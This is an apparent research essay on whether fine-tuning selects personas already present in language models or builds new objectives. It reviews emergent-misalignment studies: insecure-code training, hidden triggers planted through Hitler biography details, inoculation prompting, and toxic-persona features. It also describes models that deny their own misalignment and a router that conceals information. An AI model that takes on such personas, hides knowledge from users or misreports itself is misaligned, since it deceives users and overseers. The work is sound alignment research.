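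### Where conditioning falls short

Marks, Lindsey and Olah call the strict version of this Bayesian picture the "fine-tuning = conditioning" view. They find it somewhat too strong, partly because of an experiment with a coin.

*The persona selection model* reports an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a user's message that offered two tasks, to be decided by a coin flip. Heads meant a probability exercise with dice, and tails meant a script to help poison a city's water supply. The message broke off just before the result, and the model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants with different tasks, the model consistently favoured whichever result led to the task it preferred, whereas its base model gave each side about half the probability. Learning that the Assistant dislikes harmful work should change predictions about what the Assistant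 writes, but not about how a user's coin lands.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 also changes the subject when it has to continue a bare document of instructions for making anthrax, although nothing in the document suggests a conversation with an assistant. Comparisons of models before and after post-training have found some internal features that only the post-trained model has. These features often relate to refusals or dialogue format, and they made up less than 1% of the features in one study that Marks and colleagues cite.

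None of this requires a new objective. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may leak into everything the model writes, including other speakers' lines. If so, training would have changed the mixture's weights even in contexts about which the examples gave no evidence.

The weights on personas must depend on context. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning on human-written documents did not reliably make models broadly misaligned, but fine-tuning on the same content turned into synthetic instructions and responses did. This is hard to explain if the mixture has one fixed set of weights, because a nasty document should then favour nasty personas whatever its format. It is easier to explain if the model keeps separate beliefs about the author of a document and about the Assistant. Vetter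 and colleagues leave open whether the format or the model-generated wording matters more. An effect of the wording would be harder for the conditioning view to explain.

Another difficulty is that fine-tuning may change the personas themselves. If it changed only how much weight each persona has in the mixture, a model told to play a particular character should play it much as before. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, had models answer 30 questions about moral values in the role of each of 100 characters, with ten repetitions. GPT-4o chose the highest or lowest rating in 19% of its answers before fine-tuning and in 73% after fine-tuning on insecure code. Across four model families, a measure of how consistently models repeated their answers in each role fell by 75% on average.

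A malicious persona that intruded on every role could explain some of this. It would not explain why training on secure code also made GPT-4o's answers more extreme, with 48% at the ends of the scale, and reduced the consistency measure by 60%. None of the four model families showed a detectable loss on a test of general knowledge after the insecure-code training. Costa and Vicente conclude that the mechanism for telling characters apart deteriorates, possibly while the mixture weights also shift. That contradicts pure selection, but losing distinctions between characters does not amount to forming a new goal.

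### Reinforcement learning with a penalty

One common form of reinforcement learning fits the mixture model, even though it gives each response a reward r(y) instead of supplying a response to predict.

If training only maximised the average reward, the best possible model would put all its probability on the single highest-scoring response. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. Developers often prevent it with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the new model's responses. Here π₀(y) is the starting model's probability for a response and π(y) is the new model's. For a given prompt, training then maximises

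Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π₀(y)),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. To find the maximum, differentiate with respect to π(y), add a constant λ that keeps the probabilities summing to 1, and set the result to zero:

r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) − β − λ = 0.

Rearranging this and collecting the constants into Z gives

π(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) gives the full derivation and shows that the maximum is unique. Like Bayes' rule and the replicator equation, the result multiplies an old probability by a factor for success and divides by a total. Korbak and colleagues therefore treat the starting model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence.

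Suppose that every response from one persona gets a reward of 1, every response from the others gets 0, and β is 0.1. The rewarded persona's odds rise by a factor of exp(10), or about 22,000. If its probability starts at 0.1%, it rises to about 96%, but if it starts at one in a million, it rises to only about 2%.

The penalty explains the gap. If the personas never give the same response, moving all the probability to one with weight w incurs a penalty of β ln(1/w). For the persona at 0.1%, this is 0.69, which is less than the reward of 1 that the move would gain. For the one-in-a-million persona, the penalty is 1.38, which exceeds that reward. Halving β to 0.05 halves the penalty, and the rarer persona then rises to 99.8%.

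Real personas do not earn the same reward for every response. Putting the mixture into the formula shows that two things happen at once:

new wₖ = wₖZₖ / Z, and new pₖ(y) = pₖ(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Zₖ,

where Zₖ is the average of exp(r/β) over persona k's original responses. The first equation reweights the personas. The second changes how each one behaves.

The change within a persona can be large. Suppose a character flatters the user in one response out of ten, and flattery gets a reward of 1 and everything else gets 0. At β = 0.1, fine-tuning makes the character flatter in more than 99.9% of responses. This can happen even if no writer in the pretraining text was that consistent. Selection therefore includes considerable refinement, so a changed persona is not by itself evidence for construction.

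A persona can also gain more weight than one with a higher average reward. For example, one persona might always earn 0.6, while another earns 1 in a tenth of its responses and 0 in the rest. The second persona's average is only 0.1, but at β = 0.1 its weight grows about 5.5 times as much, because training can keep its rare successes and discard its failures.

These figures describe the optimum, which actual training may not reach. Fan notes that practical algorithms often only approximate this objective. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit penalty often gives much the same result as stopping training once the model has moved a set distance from where it started. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account doesn't yet explain why, in earlier experiments, the average reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence.

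### What counts as already present

Neither update can raise a probability from zero, but as *The Invisible Leash* (2025) explains, a standard language model gives a positive probability to every finite text that its generation rules allow. If "already present" meant "having a probability above zero", every behaviour that fine-tuning could produce would count as already present, and the selection account would be true by definition.

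A usable version needs a threshold. *The Invisible Leash* proposes one for problem-solving, where a solution is within a model's practical reach if at least one of a limited number of sampled responses passes a check. If each response succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success among m responses is 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ. A behaviour that appears in one in a million responses has about a 1% chance of appearing at least once in 10,000 responses and about a 63% chance in a million. A comparable threshold for personas might be that a short prompt reliably gets the base model to produce the character.

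The threshold matters for training as well as for definitions. The formula for the optimum adjusts every possible response, but reinforcement learning can reward only the responses that the model produces. A persona that would earn a high reward gains nothing directly if it never appears during training. Fan argues that this is why methods that reweight sampled responses first need a round of supervised training. Written demonstrations can make a behaviour common enough to reward. In genetic terms, this is closer to migration from another population than to mutation.

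### From tests of alleles to tests of models

Each method of tracing an allele's origin suggests something to look for in a language model. The analogies below are extrapolated from genetics and are not an established protocol. The last column gives first a way something new could look old, then a way something old could look new.

| Test | Selection predicts | Construction predicts | What could mimic each result |
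|---|---|---|---|
| Search the ancestors: examine the base model | The persona, or a direction that tracks it, is already there | Nothing in the base model corresponds to the objective | The "ancestor" has already had some post-training. / No one finds the prompt that brings out a rare persona. |
| Repeat the experiment: fine-tune several copies | The copies express the same persona through the same directions | The copies reach the reward through different machinery | Identical training builds the same new mechanism each time. / Chance favours different existing personas. |
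| Measure speed and timing | A few examples are enough, and all copies change together | The change needs long training and appears late, perhaps in one copy | A simple new mechanism is quick to learn. / A very rare persona stays out of sight for a long time. |
| Measure traits that training did not target | They shift in the combinations found among the base model's personas | They shift only as the new objective requires | The objective calls for traits that often occur together in people. / Training damages the personas. |
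| Separate linked traits: block or add a persona direction | Blocking it prevents the change, and adding it produces the change without training | The objective develops despite the block | The new objective depends on the blocked direction. / Training reaches the same persona by another route. |
| Change the founders: alter the pretraining text | The result depends on which characters the text contains | The same reward gives the same objective whatever the characters | The new text teaches skills that the objective needs. / Other characters replace the missing ones. |
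| Keep selecting | Change slows as the best available personas take over | New goal-directed behaviour keeps appearing | The tasks become too easy to reward anything more. / Old traits combine in new ways. |

The first row depends on which model counts as the ancestor, a difficulty the milk-digestion allele also raised. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies a small set of persona directions that exist before a model is fine-tuned on bad examples. But the researchers extracted them from a model that had already been instruction-tuned, which is itself a form of post-training, so the directions may not date from pretraining.

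The fourth row applies the breeder's equation to character. If people who write sabotaged code also tend to be contemptuous, a base model will have learned that association, and training it on sabotaged code should also make it more contemptuous. A new objective could produce both the sabotage and the contempt if contempt served that objective. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need cases where the associations between traits in people predict one change and the objective requires the opposite.

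### Where the analogy breaks down

Mutations arise whether or not they will be useful, and Iacovacci treats the simplest kind as close to a randomised experiment. Gradient descent instead computes which small change to each weight would improve the result, then makes that change. It doesn't depend on useful mutations arising by chance, so the waiting times that Hermisson and Pennings calculated are no reason to think new objectives are rare in language models.

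Building a new objective may still be hard. A gradient only identifies small changes that help immediately. Strengthening a persona that already works will often be one of them, but a partly built mechanism may not help at all. In reinforcement learning, it can also take time for the model to produce something worth rewarding.

Personas also share the weights of a single network, so training one can alter the others, as Costa and Vicente seem to have observed. Flies carry separate copies of their genes, so selection for one fly's allele doesn't change another fly's DNA. A persona that training has suppressed may still be recoverable, because softmax weights remain above zero throughout any finite period of training, as *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* points out. An allele that disappears from a population returns only through mutation or migration.

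Personas may not be separate units. If characters vary continuously in traits such as warmth and honesty, the model contains no definite number of them, and a persona's starting weight of 1% depends on where a researcher draws the boundaries. Personas would then be more like body weight than like a single allele. Selection can also push a continuous trait beyond the range of the original population, as it did in the low-oxygen flies, so fine-tuning could produce an assistant more patient than anyone in the pretraining text without adding anything fundamentally new.

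### Old parts with a new function

The forelimb comparison in *The persona selection model* suggests that fine-tuning could have an outcome between selection and construction, in which existing parts take on a new function. Bats inherited their wing bones from an ancestor that did not fly, so a biologist who dated only the bones would miss that flight evolved later.

Marks and colleagues give an example of how this could happen in a language model. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train the model to be well informed but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn a version of Alice who lies, or it might simulate Alice as usual and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob doesn't know about the 2024 Olympics, so no persona lies, but the system as a whole still conceals information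 it could have given the user.

In the mixture model, both characters existed before fine-tuning and neither has changed. Fine-tuning has changed the rule that sets their weights for each prompt. The formula places no limit on how complex that rule can become, so it can describe either an ordinary shift towards a more suitable character or a router that pursues an outcome no character wants. Finding that all of an assistant's personas date from pretraining would therefore not rule out a new objective. Researchers would also have to test the rule for choosing among them, for example by removing Bob and seeing whether the system finds another way to hide what it knows.

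### Breeding and arguments from evolution

Some writers on AI alignment think selective breeding is a better analogy for training than natural selection. Developers choose the training text and what to reward, as breeders choose which animals to mate and for what purpose. Dogs became suited to the lives people gave them without acquiring a general drive to leave as many descendants as possible. By the same reasoning, a model should acquire behaviour that fits its training tasks rather than a general desire for reward.

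Breeding also brings the comparison closer to the selection account, since a breeder mostly works with variation that the animals already have. But it still doesn't account for directed change. A breeder has to wait for a suitable puppy, while gradient descent adjusts the network itself after each batch of examples. People who favour the breeding analogy acknowledge this difference, and some see it as a reason for optimism, because it should let developers instil complicated values that no breeder could select for.

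Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, disputes the argument that AI abilities will leap ahead suddenly because human abilities did. Pope attributes the human leap to culture. Animals learn a great deal during their lives, but nearly all of it is lost when they die, and evolution passes on only small changes in the genes. Once culture let people hand down what they had learned, progress became far faster. AI training doesn't discard nearly everything a model learns after each small update, so it can't get a similar speedup from starting to retain it. In Pope's view, evolutionary history is evidence about AI only where the same mechanism operates in both.

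The mixture model passes that test for reweighting, which follows the same equation for fruit flies as for hypotheses about a speaker. The counts of examples therefore hold wherever training works by reweighting. The model doesn't pass for the supply of new variants, because mutations and gradients produce them in different ways. We therefore can't use the rate at which wild populations adapt through new mutations to estimate how often fine-tuning builds new objectives.

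## Narrow training that changes behaviour broadly

In 2025 Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Supporters of the selection account regard this result as some of their best evidence. But a change can also spread from one behaviour to another without involving a persona, so the breadth of the change may be weaker evidence than it seems.

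### The insecure-code experiment

Each of the 6,000 training examples paired an ordinary programming request with code that contained a security flaw, such as one that lets an attacker insert commands into a database query. The users hadn't asked for the flaws, and the replies didn't mention them. For the main test, Betley and colleagues chose eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck or what the model really thinks about women and men. Another model scored the answers for alignment and for coherence, so that incoherent answers would not be counted as misaligned.

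About 20% of GPT-4o's answers to these questions were misaligned. The rate was about 6% on a larger set of questions that the researchers had registered in advance, so the choice of questions matters a lot. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, give later rates of about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and 4.7% for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model. When they repeated the Qwen experiment with their own scoring, 16 of 400 answers were misaligned, compared with none of 400 from a model trained on secure code. Larger models seem to be more affected. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.67 between a model's size and the severity of the effect, which appeared consistently only in models with more than 200 billion weights. In those experiments, the models mastered the coding task before they became misaligned.

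Betley and colleagues also trained two kinds of control model. They trained one on secure answers to the same requests. They trained the other on the same insecure code, but the users in the training data asked for the flaws and gave a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security class. Neither became broadly misaligned. The second control is more informative because only the apparent motive for writing the code had changed.

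Giving a good reason for the insecure code removed most of the misalignment, but in GPT-4.1 some remained in contexts that resembled the training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on the teaching examples and confirmed that it gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual eight questions. When they wrapped each question in a note about preparing materials for a class, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same note. GPT-4o hardly showed the effect, at 0.3%.

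### Training examples as evidence about their author

If fine-tuning selects existing personas, narrow training should change behaviour broadly, because each training example is a clue to who is speaking. Most people's traits are correlated, so a clue about one trait is also a clue about others.

A single flawed script is more likely to come from a careless programmer than from a saboteur, because there are more careless programmers. But the training set contains thousands of flawed scripts in a row. If a saboteur is even somewhat more likely to leave a flaw each time, the odds soon favour the saboteur, just as they came to favour the malicious persona in the mixture model.

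A helpful programmer and a saboteur will both supply flawed code if the user asks for it. Training examples that include such a request therefore hardly favour either persona, which fits the result of the teaching control.

Other results fit the selection account less neatly. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on harmless but unpopular tastes in art, music and literature, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The model became somewhat misaligned, while a model trained on popular tastes did not. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model treats the odd preferences as evidence of ill intent. That may be right, since internet trolls say this sort of thing. But one can imagine a suitable character for almost any result after seeing it, so this explanation supports selection less strongly than a prediction made beforehand would.

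### Archaic birds and a borrowed biography

Betley and colleagues (2025) give a better case in a later paper on what they call weird generalization. They trained GPT-4.1 to answer requests for a bird species with one of 208 obsolete names from Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838). The model took on a broad 19th-century persona. Marks and colleagues note, for example, that it would say the United States has 38 states.

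Bird names are connected to the number of states only through the kind of person who uses them. The model's answer of 38 states is wrong for 1838, when there were 26; there were 38 only from 1876 to 1889. The model therefore seems to have drawn on a general idea of the 19th century rather than on the book's author. A loss of safety training can't explain the result either, since neither the bird names nor the answer about states is harmful.

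In another experiment from that paper, the training data included 90 examples giving harmless personal details that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner. These examples used an unusual answer format, while 3,000 ordinary examples did not. When Dubiński and colleagues trained models on this data and asked for their name in that format, the models identified themselves as Hitler 31% of the time. They also gave misaligned answers to 11% of the usual questions. No single detail identifies Hitler, so the models had to combine them, and they took on harmful views as well as his name.

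The bird-name effect was much weaker in open models, until Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found a way to strengthen it. They put the name Michael in front of 600 requests that received archaic answers. After this training, 8.1% of the answers that Qwen3-8B gave to Michael's general questions sounded 19th-century. They then added 20,000 examples in which James or Alice asked for a bird and received a name still in use. The rate for Michael rose to 71.9%, while it stayed low for other names. (A model judged the answers, and Clarke and colleagues found it lenient.)

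Clarke and colleagues found the same pattern in a small network that classifies handwritten digits, so it can arise without any characters to choose from. They put a white patch on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled all of them 7. The network then misread 9.8% of patched images of other digits as 7. After they added 9,000 unpatched images of 0 to 4 with correct labels, it misread 60.5% of them as 7. The result with Michael could still involve reasoning about characters, since the ordinary names make the archaic ones look peculiar to conversations with him.

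They explain both results with a simple regression. When a cue and a task always occur together, the regression can't separate their effects, and it attributes the odd answers mostly to the task. Adding examples of the task without the cue shifts the attribution to the cue. How a persona becomes tied to a name is therefore poor evidence for selection, and the persona's contents, such as the 38 states, are much better evidence.

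### Inoculation prompting

If training examples work as evidence, developers should be able to change what an example implies without changing the behaviour in it. Tan and colleagues did this with a method called inoculation prompting. They added the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts and left it out when they tested the model. With insecure code, answers that cheat their grading criteria, and the unpopular tastes, GPT-4.1 still learned the narrow behaviour but became far less misaligned in general than it did without the sentence.

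The wording had to describe the problem. For insecure code, a sentence about subtle errors in the model's programs also worked. A similar sentence that didn't mention errors failed, as did a meaningless string of characters.

Tan and colleagues also taught a model what a prompt meant before using that prompt in further training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer in Spanish when told that it was Bob and in capital letters when told that it was Alice. They then trained it further on answers in capitalised Spanish. When the training prompts included "You are Bob.", the model mostly learned to use capitals and not Spanish. The prompt worked about as well as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish. This is what selection predicts, because the name helps only if the model already associates Bob with Spanish. The matching experiment with Alice had a weaker effect, and the researchers don't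 know why.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the idea in four other settings. Prompts that brought out the unwanted behaviour more strongly before training tended to work better as inoculation. The correlations were 0.57 for cheating on programming tests, 0.57 for agreeing with users' wrong answers in mathematics, 0.69 for abusive replies on Reddit and 0.90 for scoring restaurant reviews. The pattern did not hold for one base model, where several prompts worked even though none had brought out any cheating before training.

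An experiment with restaurant reviews makes it harder to use inoculation as evidence for personas. Wichers and colleagues trained a model to score reviews from 0 to 4, using data in which every review that mentioned ambience scored 3 or 4 and every other review scored 2 or less. The model would normally learn to rely on this accidental pattern, but it did so much less if the training prompts had told it to give higher scores for ambience. It is hard to see what persona this could involve. Tan and colleagues offer a more general explanation: a prompt that makes the behaviour less surprising leaves less error for training to correct, so the weights change less in ways that affect other contexts. This could happen because the prompt selects an existing persona, but the explanation doesn't depend on that.

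Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculation can also leave a model with a trigger. They trained GPT-4.1 on the Hitler details with a prompt about adopting an unexpected character when role-playing. Without a system prompt, most of the resulting models never or almost never gave Hitler's name. With the training prompt, they gave it nearly every time. But many also gave it under the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". As evidence about the speaker, that instruction should have made Hitler less likely. The models seem to have responded partly to the wording, as the digit classifier responded to its white patch.

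### Spill-over and the easier solution

The rival explanation starts from the fact that a network uses many of the same weights for code and for conversation. A change that makes insecure code more likely will also alter its answers to other questions. If η is the size of a gradient step on a training example x, the step changes the loss on some other text z by approximately

−η ∇L(x) · ∇L(z),

where ∇L(x) lists how quickly the loss on x changes with each weight. If the two lists point in similar directions, training on x makes z more likely as well. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) applies this idea to emergent misalignment by comparing the gradients of insecure-code examples with those of the harmful answers that misaligned models give.

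Spill-over should be strongest on prompts that the network represents similarly to its training data. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 822 prompts from real chatbot users, measuring how far each prompt's activations lay from the average for the training examples before any harmful training. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, nearer prompts drew more harmful answers after training. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, compared with −0.07 in the original models. The −0.73 figure somewhat overstates the relationship, because it uses the best layer of each model and averages the prompts in groups of up to 20, which hides a lot of scatter.

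The form of the training data also affected misalignment. Li and colleagues rewrote harmful advice as programming exercises and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. The code versions produced less misalignment, with an average drop of 52.5%.

Li and colleagues also compared models fine-tuned on insecure code with models that were only prompted to be evil. The correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.75 for the fine-tuned models and −0.08 for the prompted ones, and they conclude that emergent misalignment isn't a switch to a general evil persona. But the correlations for the prompted models ranged from −0.66 to +0.69, and in one of the four models, Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, prompting and fine-tuning gave almost exactly the same correlation.

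Selection also allows for a villain persona that appears only in some contexts. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, while the rest were safe. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions, but when they changed a question about being bored on a road trip to one about a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. Spill-over explains this by the similarity between the fishing trip and the recipes. On the selection account, the model has learned that the Assistant is malicious only when fish are involved. That would be an odd trait for a person, but a mixture whose weights depend on the prompt can easily represent it.

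*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) describes the same split between explanations based on personas and those based on similarity to the training data. It also cites an earlier finding that fine-tuning on harmless answers can slightly weaken a model's alignment. This weakening is easier to explain as a side effect than as a change of character.

A model could in principle learn to give bad medical advice and behave well otherwise, and similarity doesn't explain why training produces a broad change instead. Soligo and colleagues (2026) compared the two outcomes in *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard*. According to the summary in *Follow the Gradient*, the broad solution has a lower loss on the training data than the narrow one, is more stable, and has more influence on the model's predictions on pretraining text. These differences should make gradient descent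 more likely to reach the broad solution.

This could support either explanation. If pretraining already taught the model to represent bad characters, strengthening that representation is an easy way to fit thousands of bad answers. But some other shared mechanism might fit them just as easily, and we can't tell from a lower loss which one training has used.

Drake and Eberstadt treat the misaligned persona as a shortcut of this kind, and argue that a training method with enough freedom to change the network shouldn't need it. When they trained Qwen2.5-32B on the insecure code, 3.4% of answers were misaligned with LoRA, which makes only a restricted change to the weights, compared with 0.3% with full fine-tuning. If the examples mattered only as evidence about their author, the training method should have made much less difference.

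This result may be specific to the model and the data, though. Full fine-tuning on openly harmful medical advice did make the same model broadly misaligned, at a rate of roughly 20%. According to Costa and Vicente, OpenAI's fine-tuning service also changes all the weights, yet both GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 become misaligned when the service is used to train them on insecure code.

### Predictions that could separate them

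If fine-tuning selects a character, new behaviours should match those of people who resemble that character, even on subjects far from the training data. Changing the apparent motive behind the training answers should affect the model's behaviour, even if the answers stay the same. The model's description of itself should also change, unless the character is a liar. If the training instead spills over into other behaviour, harm should decrease as subjects get further from the training data, and it should depend on details such as format and training method. The resulting traits may or may not make sense together as one person.

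So far, the bird names and the teaching control favour selection, while the effects of distance, format and LoRA favour spill-over. The two explanations are not fully independent, though. A network learns its representations from human writing, so two topics may lie close together in its activations because the same sort of person talks about both. A better test would combine questions close to the training data on which the supposed character would behave normally with distant questions on which it would behave badly.

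### Models that disown their harmful answers

Self-description is easier to test. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, used LoRA to train Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct separately on each of six harmful datasets. They asked each model 350 questions on sensitive or dangerous subjects, ten times each, and counted a question as harmful if its worst answer scored above 3 on a 1-to-5 scale. They also showed the models descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system 150 times and asked which system the models resembled more.

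| Training data | Questions with a harmful answer | Description chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice, extreme sports, bad medical advice | 87–93% | Misaligned, in 96–100% of trials |
| Insecure code | 65% | Aligned, in every trial |
| Bad security advice | 97% | Aligned, in every trial |
| Bad legal advice | 92% | Aligned, in every trial |

In another test, the models had to identify which of two answers was their own, where the other answer took the opposite position. The model trained on financial advice recognised 99% of its most harmful answers. The one trained on insecure code recognised 97% of its harmless answers but only 14% of its most harmful ones, far below the 50% expected from guessing. The Llama 3.1 70B models split the same way between the two descriptions, though less sharply. Those trained on financial, sports and medical advice chose the misaligned system in 76–95%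 of trials, and the other three chose the aligned one in 86–99%.

A single malicious character does not obviously account for both groups. Saboteurs hide what they do, which might explain why a model trained on secretly flawed code denies being misaligned. But the legal and medical datasets both consist of bad advice, and it isn't clear why a model trained on the legal data should deny being misaligned when one trained on the medical data admits it. Weckauff and colleagues don't know which property of the data causes the difference.

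When asked directly how misaligned they were on a scale from 0 to 1, even the models that chose the aligned description averaged 0.28 to 0.41, compared with 0.04 for the original model. In a preliminary look at the activations, the direction that tracked harmful answers was nearly perpendicular to the one that tracked self-assessment. The two traits may therefore be able to change separately, with some datasets shifting both and others shifting mainly the harmful answers. This is compatible with selection among loosely connected traits, but it doesn't look much like selection of a whole persona.

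### When the characters blur

In Costa and Vicente's role-playing experiment, four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3.5-397B) gave more extreme and less consistent answers to a moral questionnaire after harmful fine-tuning. This raises a different difficulty, because it suggests that such fine-tuning damages the set of characters the model is supposed to select from.

Costa and Vicente used KL divergence to measure how much the models' answers changed overall. The average divergence from the original models' answers was 2.03 bits for models trained on insecure code and 0.57 bits for those trained on secure code. After insecure-code training, GPT-4o's ten repeated answers differed by at least four points on a scale from 0 to 5 in 109 of 3,000 combinations of character and question. This happened twice after training on secure code and never in the original model.

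Training on secure code had also made answers to the moral questionnaire more extreme, which left some doubt about how much the harmful data contributed. The contrast was clearer on a personality questionnaire, where GPT-4o chose the highest or lowest rating in 29.8% of its answers before fine-tuning, 27.1% after training on secure code and 60.4% after training on insecure code. The insecure-code model could still follow simple instructions. It looked up numbers in a shuffled table without a mistake in 300 attempts.

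Costa and Vicente then recorded the activations of Qwen3-235B as it took on 1,000 different characters. They calculated the participation ratio,

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …),

where each λ is the variance of the activations along one independent direction. Four directions with equal variance give a ratio of 4, whereas a single direction that holds nearly all the variance gives a ratio close to 1. Shifting every character towards villainy by the same amount would leave the ratio unchanged. In the final layer, the ratio was 10.5% lower after insecure code than in the original model, a fall about 7 percentage points larger than after secure code. Over all 94 layers, however, the average difference between the two kinds of training was only about half a point, and there was just one training run of each kind.

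The misaligned models also don't answer much like any villain that Costa and Vicente tested. When the original models played toxic characters, they gave low ratings to care and fairness. Most of the insecure-code models, answering without a role, rated nearly every moral value highly. A villain lying on the questionnaire might give these high ratings, but so would a model that had lost some of its ability to distinguish between values.

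### What breadth alone can establish

When training on one trait changes another, the two must be connected somewhere in the model, but the change doesn't show whether that connection existed before fine-tuning. For example, training a model on insecure code could make it contemptuous of people because both traits belong to a character it learned in pretraining, or because fine-tuning created a mechanism that makes harmful answers of every kind more likely.

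The bird names are an exception because the training examples could not have taught the model to connect an obsolete name for a hawk with a count of 38 states. That connection must have come from earlier training. Harmful answers are less distinctive, because a general tendency towards harm would produce much the same answers whether it came from earlier training or from fine-tuning.

These experiments are also an easy test for the selection account. Nearly all of them train a model on written answers rather than rewarding it for results, so they provide little evidence about what objectives reinforcement learning might build.

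## Whether persona directions exist before fine-tuning

Researchers can often examine the exact base model from which post-training started. Its weights stay fixed after pretraining, so training later models from it doesn't change it. But recent pretraining text includes many conversations with earlier chatbots, so a new base model may have learned some of its assistant-like traits from text that reflects other models' post-training.

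A persona direction is a direction in a model's activations that tracks a character trait and changes the model's behaviour when researchers add or remove it. If fine-tuning selects existing personas, the persona directions that shape a finished assistant's behaviour should already exist in its base model.

### How researchers find a direction

The simplest method compares averages. Chen, Arditi and colleagues developed it for instruction-tuned models in *Persona Vectors* (2025). To find a direction for evil, for example, researchers take these steps:

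1. They write some instructions that ask for evil answers and others that ask for harmless ones.
2. The model answers the same questions under both kinds of instruction.
3. A second model scores every answer for evil and for coherence, and the researchers discard the answers that fail.
4. They average the activations at one layer of the network over the words of the remaining answers, separately for the two kinds.
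5. They subtract the harmless average from the evil one.

If each activation had only two numbers, averaging (5, 2) for evil answers and (1, 2) for harmless ones, subtracting the second average from the first would give the vector (4, 0). The subtraction cancels out whatever the two sets of answers have in common, such as the subject of the questions. Researchers can then measure how far the activations for a new text point along this vector, or steer the model by adding a multiple of the vector to the model's activations.

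Subtraction gives a vector for any two sets of text, so a vector is weak evidence that a model represents a trait unless steering with it changes that trait. Steering did change the traits that Chen and colleagues studied, which include evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. *The persona selection model* emphasises the further result that system prompts, examples in the prompt and training data can all shift a model along the same vectors. Fine-tuning would then resemble a permanent prompt. Chen and colleagues also broke the evil vector down into finer features, such as psychological manipulation and insults, which are active on pretraining text that illustrates them. But they extracted the vector from models that had already been post-trained.

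Sparse autoencoders don't require anyone to choose a trait first. An autoencoder learns a long list of directions d₁, d₂, … and approximates each activation x as

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b,

where b is a constant and nearly all the strengths f₁, f₂, … are zero for any given word. To find out what a feature tracks, researchers read the passages in which its strength is highest.

### The toxic persona in GPT-4o

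The best-known persona feature comes from OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025). The researchers trained an autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the base model of GPT-4o, then applied it to the finished GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad advice or insecure code. They ranked the features by how much fine-tuning raised their average activation on 44 test prompts, steered the model with each of the top 1,000, and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

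One of the ten features, which Wang and colleagues call the toxic persona, is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents. It also responds to jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards) that ask the model to adopt a persona. Adding the feature to ordinary GPT-4o produced misaligned answers in the style of a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. In the fine-tuned models they compared, the change in this feature alone separated the misaligned from the aligned without error.

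The feature became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although the model still scored zero on the misalignment test. The mixture model predicts a similar pattern when a persona's weight in the mixture is growing but the persona is still too rare to appear in a few dozen samples.

Most of the other nine features relate to sarcasm or fiction, and they have different effects. Steering with the toxic persona feature made the model recommend breaking the law more often but did not increase its factual errors, whereas steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire did. Fine-tuning on each harmful dataset increased the activation of a different combination of features, and no fine-tuned model's misbehavior exactly matched what any single feature would predict. If this is selection, it acts on many features at once.

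However, the method could not have found a new direction. The autoencoder learned its features from the base model, so anything fine-tuning added would have ended up in the part of the activations the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. The steering results show that old features strongly influence the misbehaviour, but they don't show whether new ones do too. Wang and colleagues also point out that their fine-tuning was brief, so they expected the model's representations to change little. A full post-training run might change them more.

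### The Assistant among other characters

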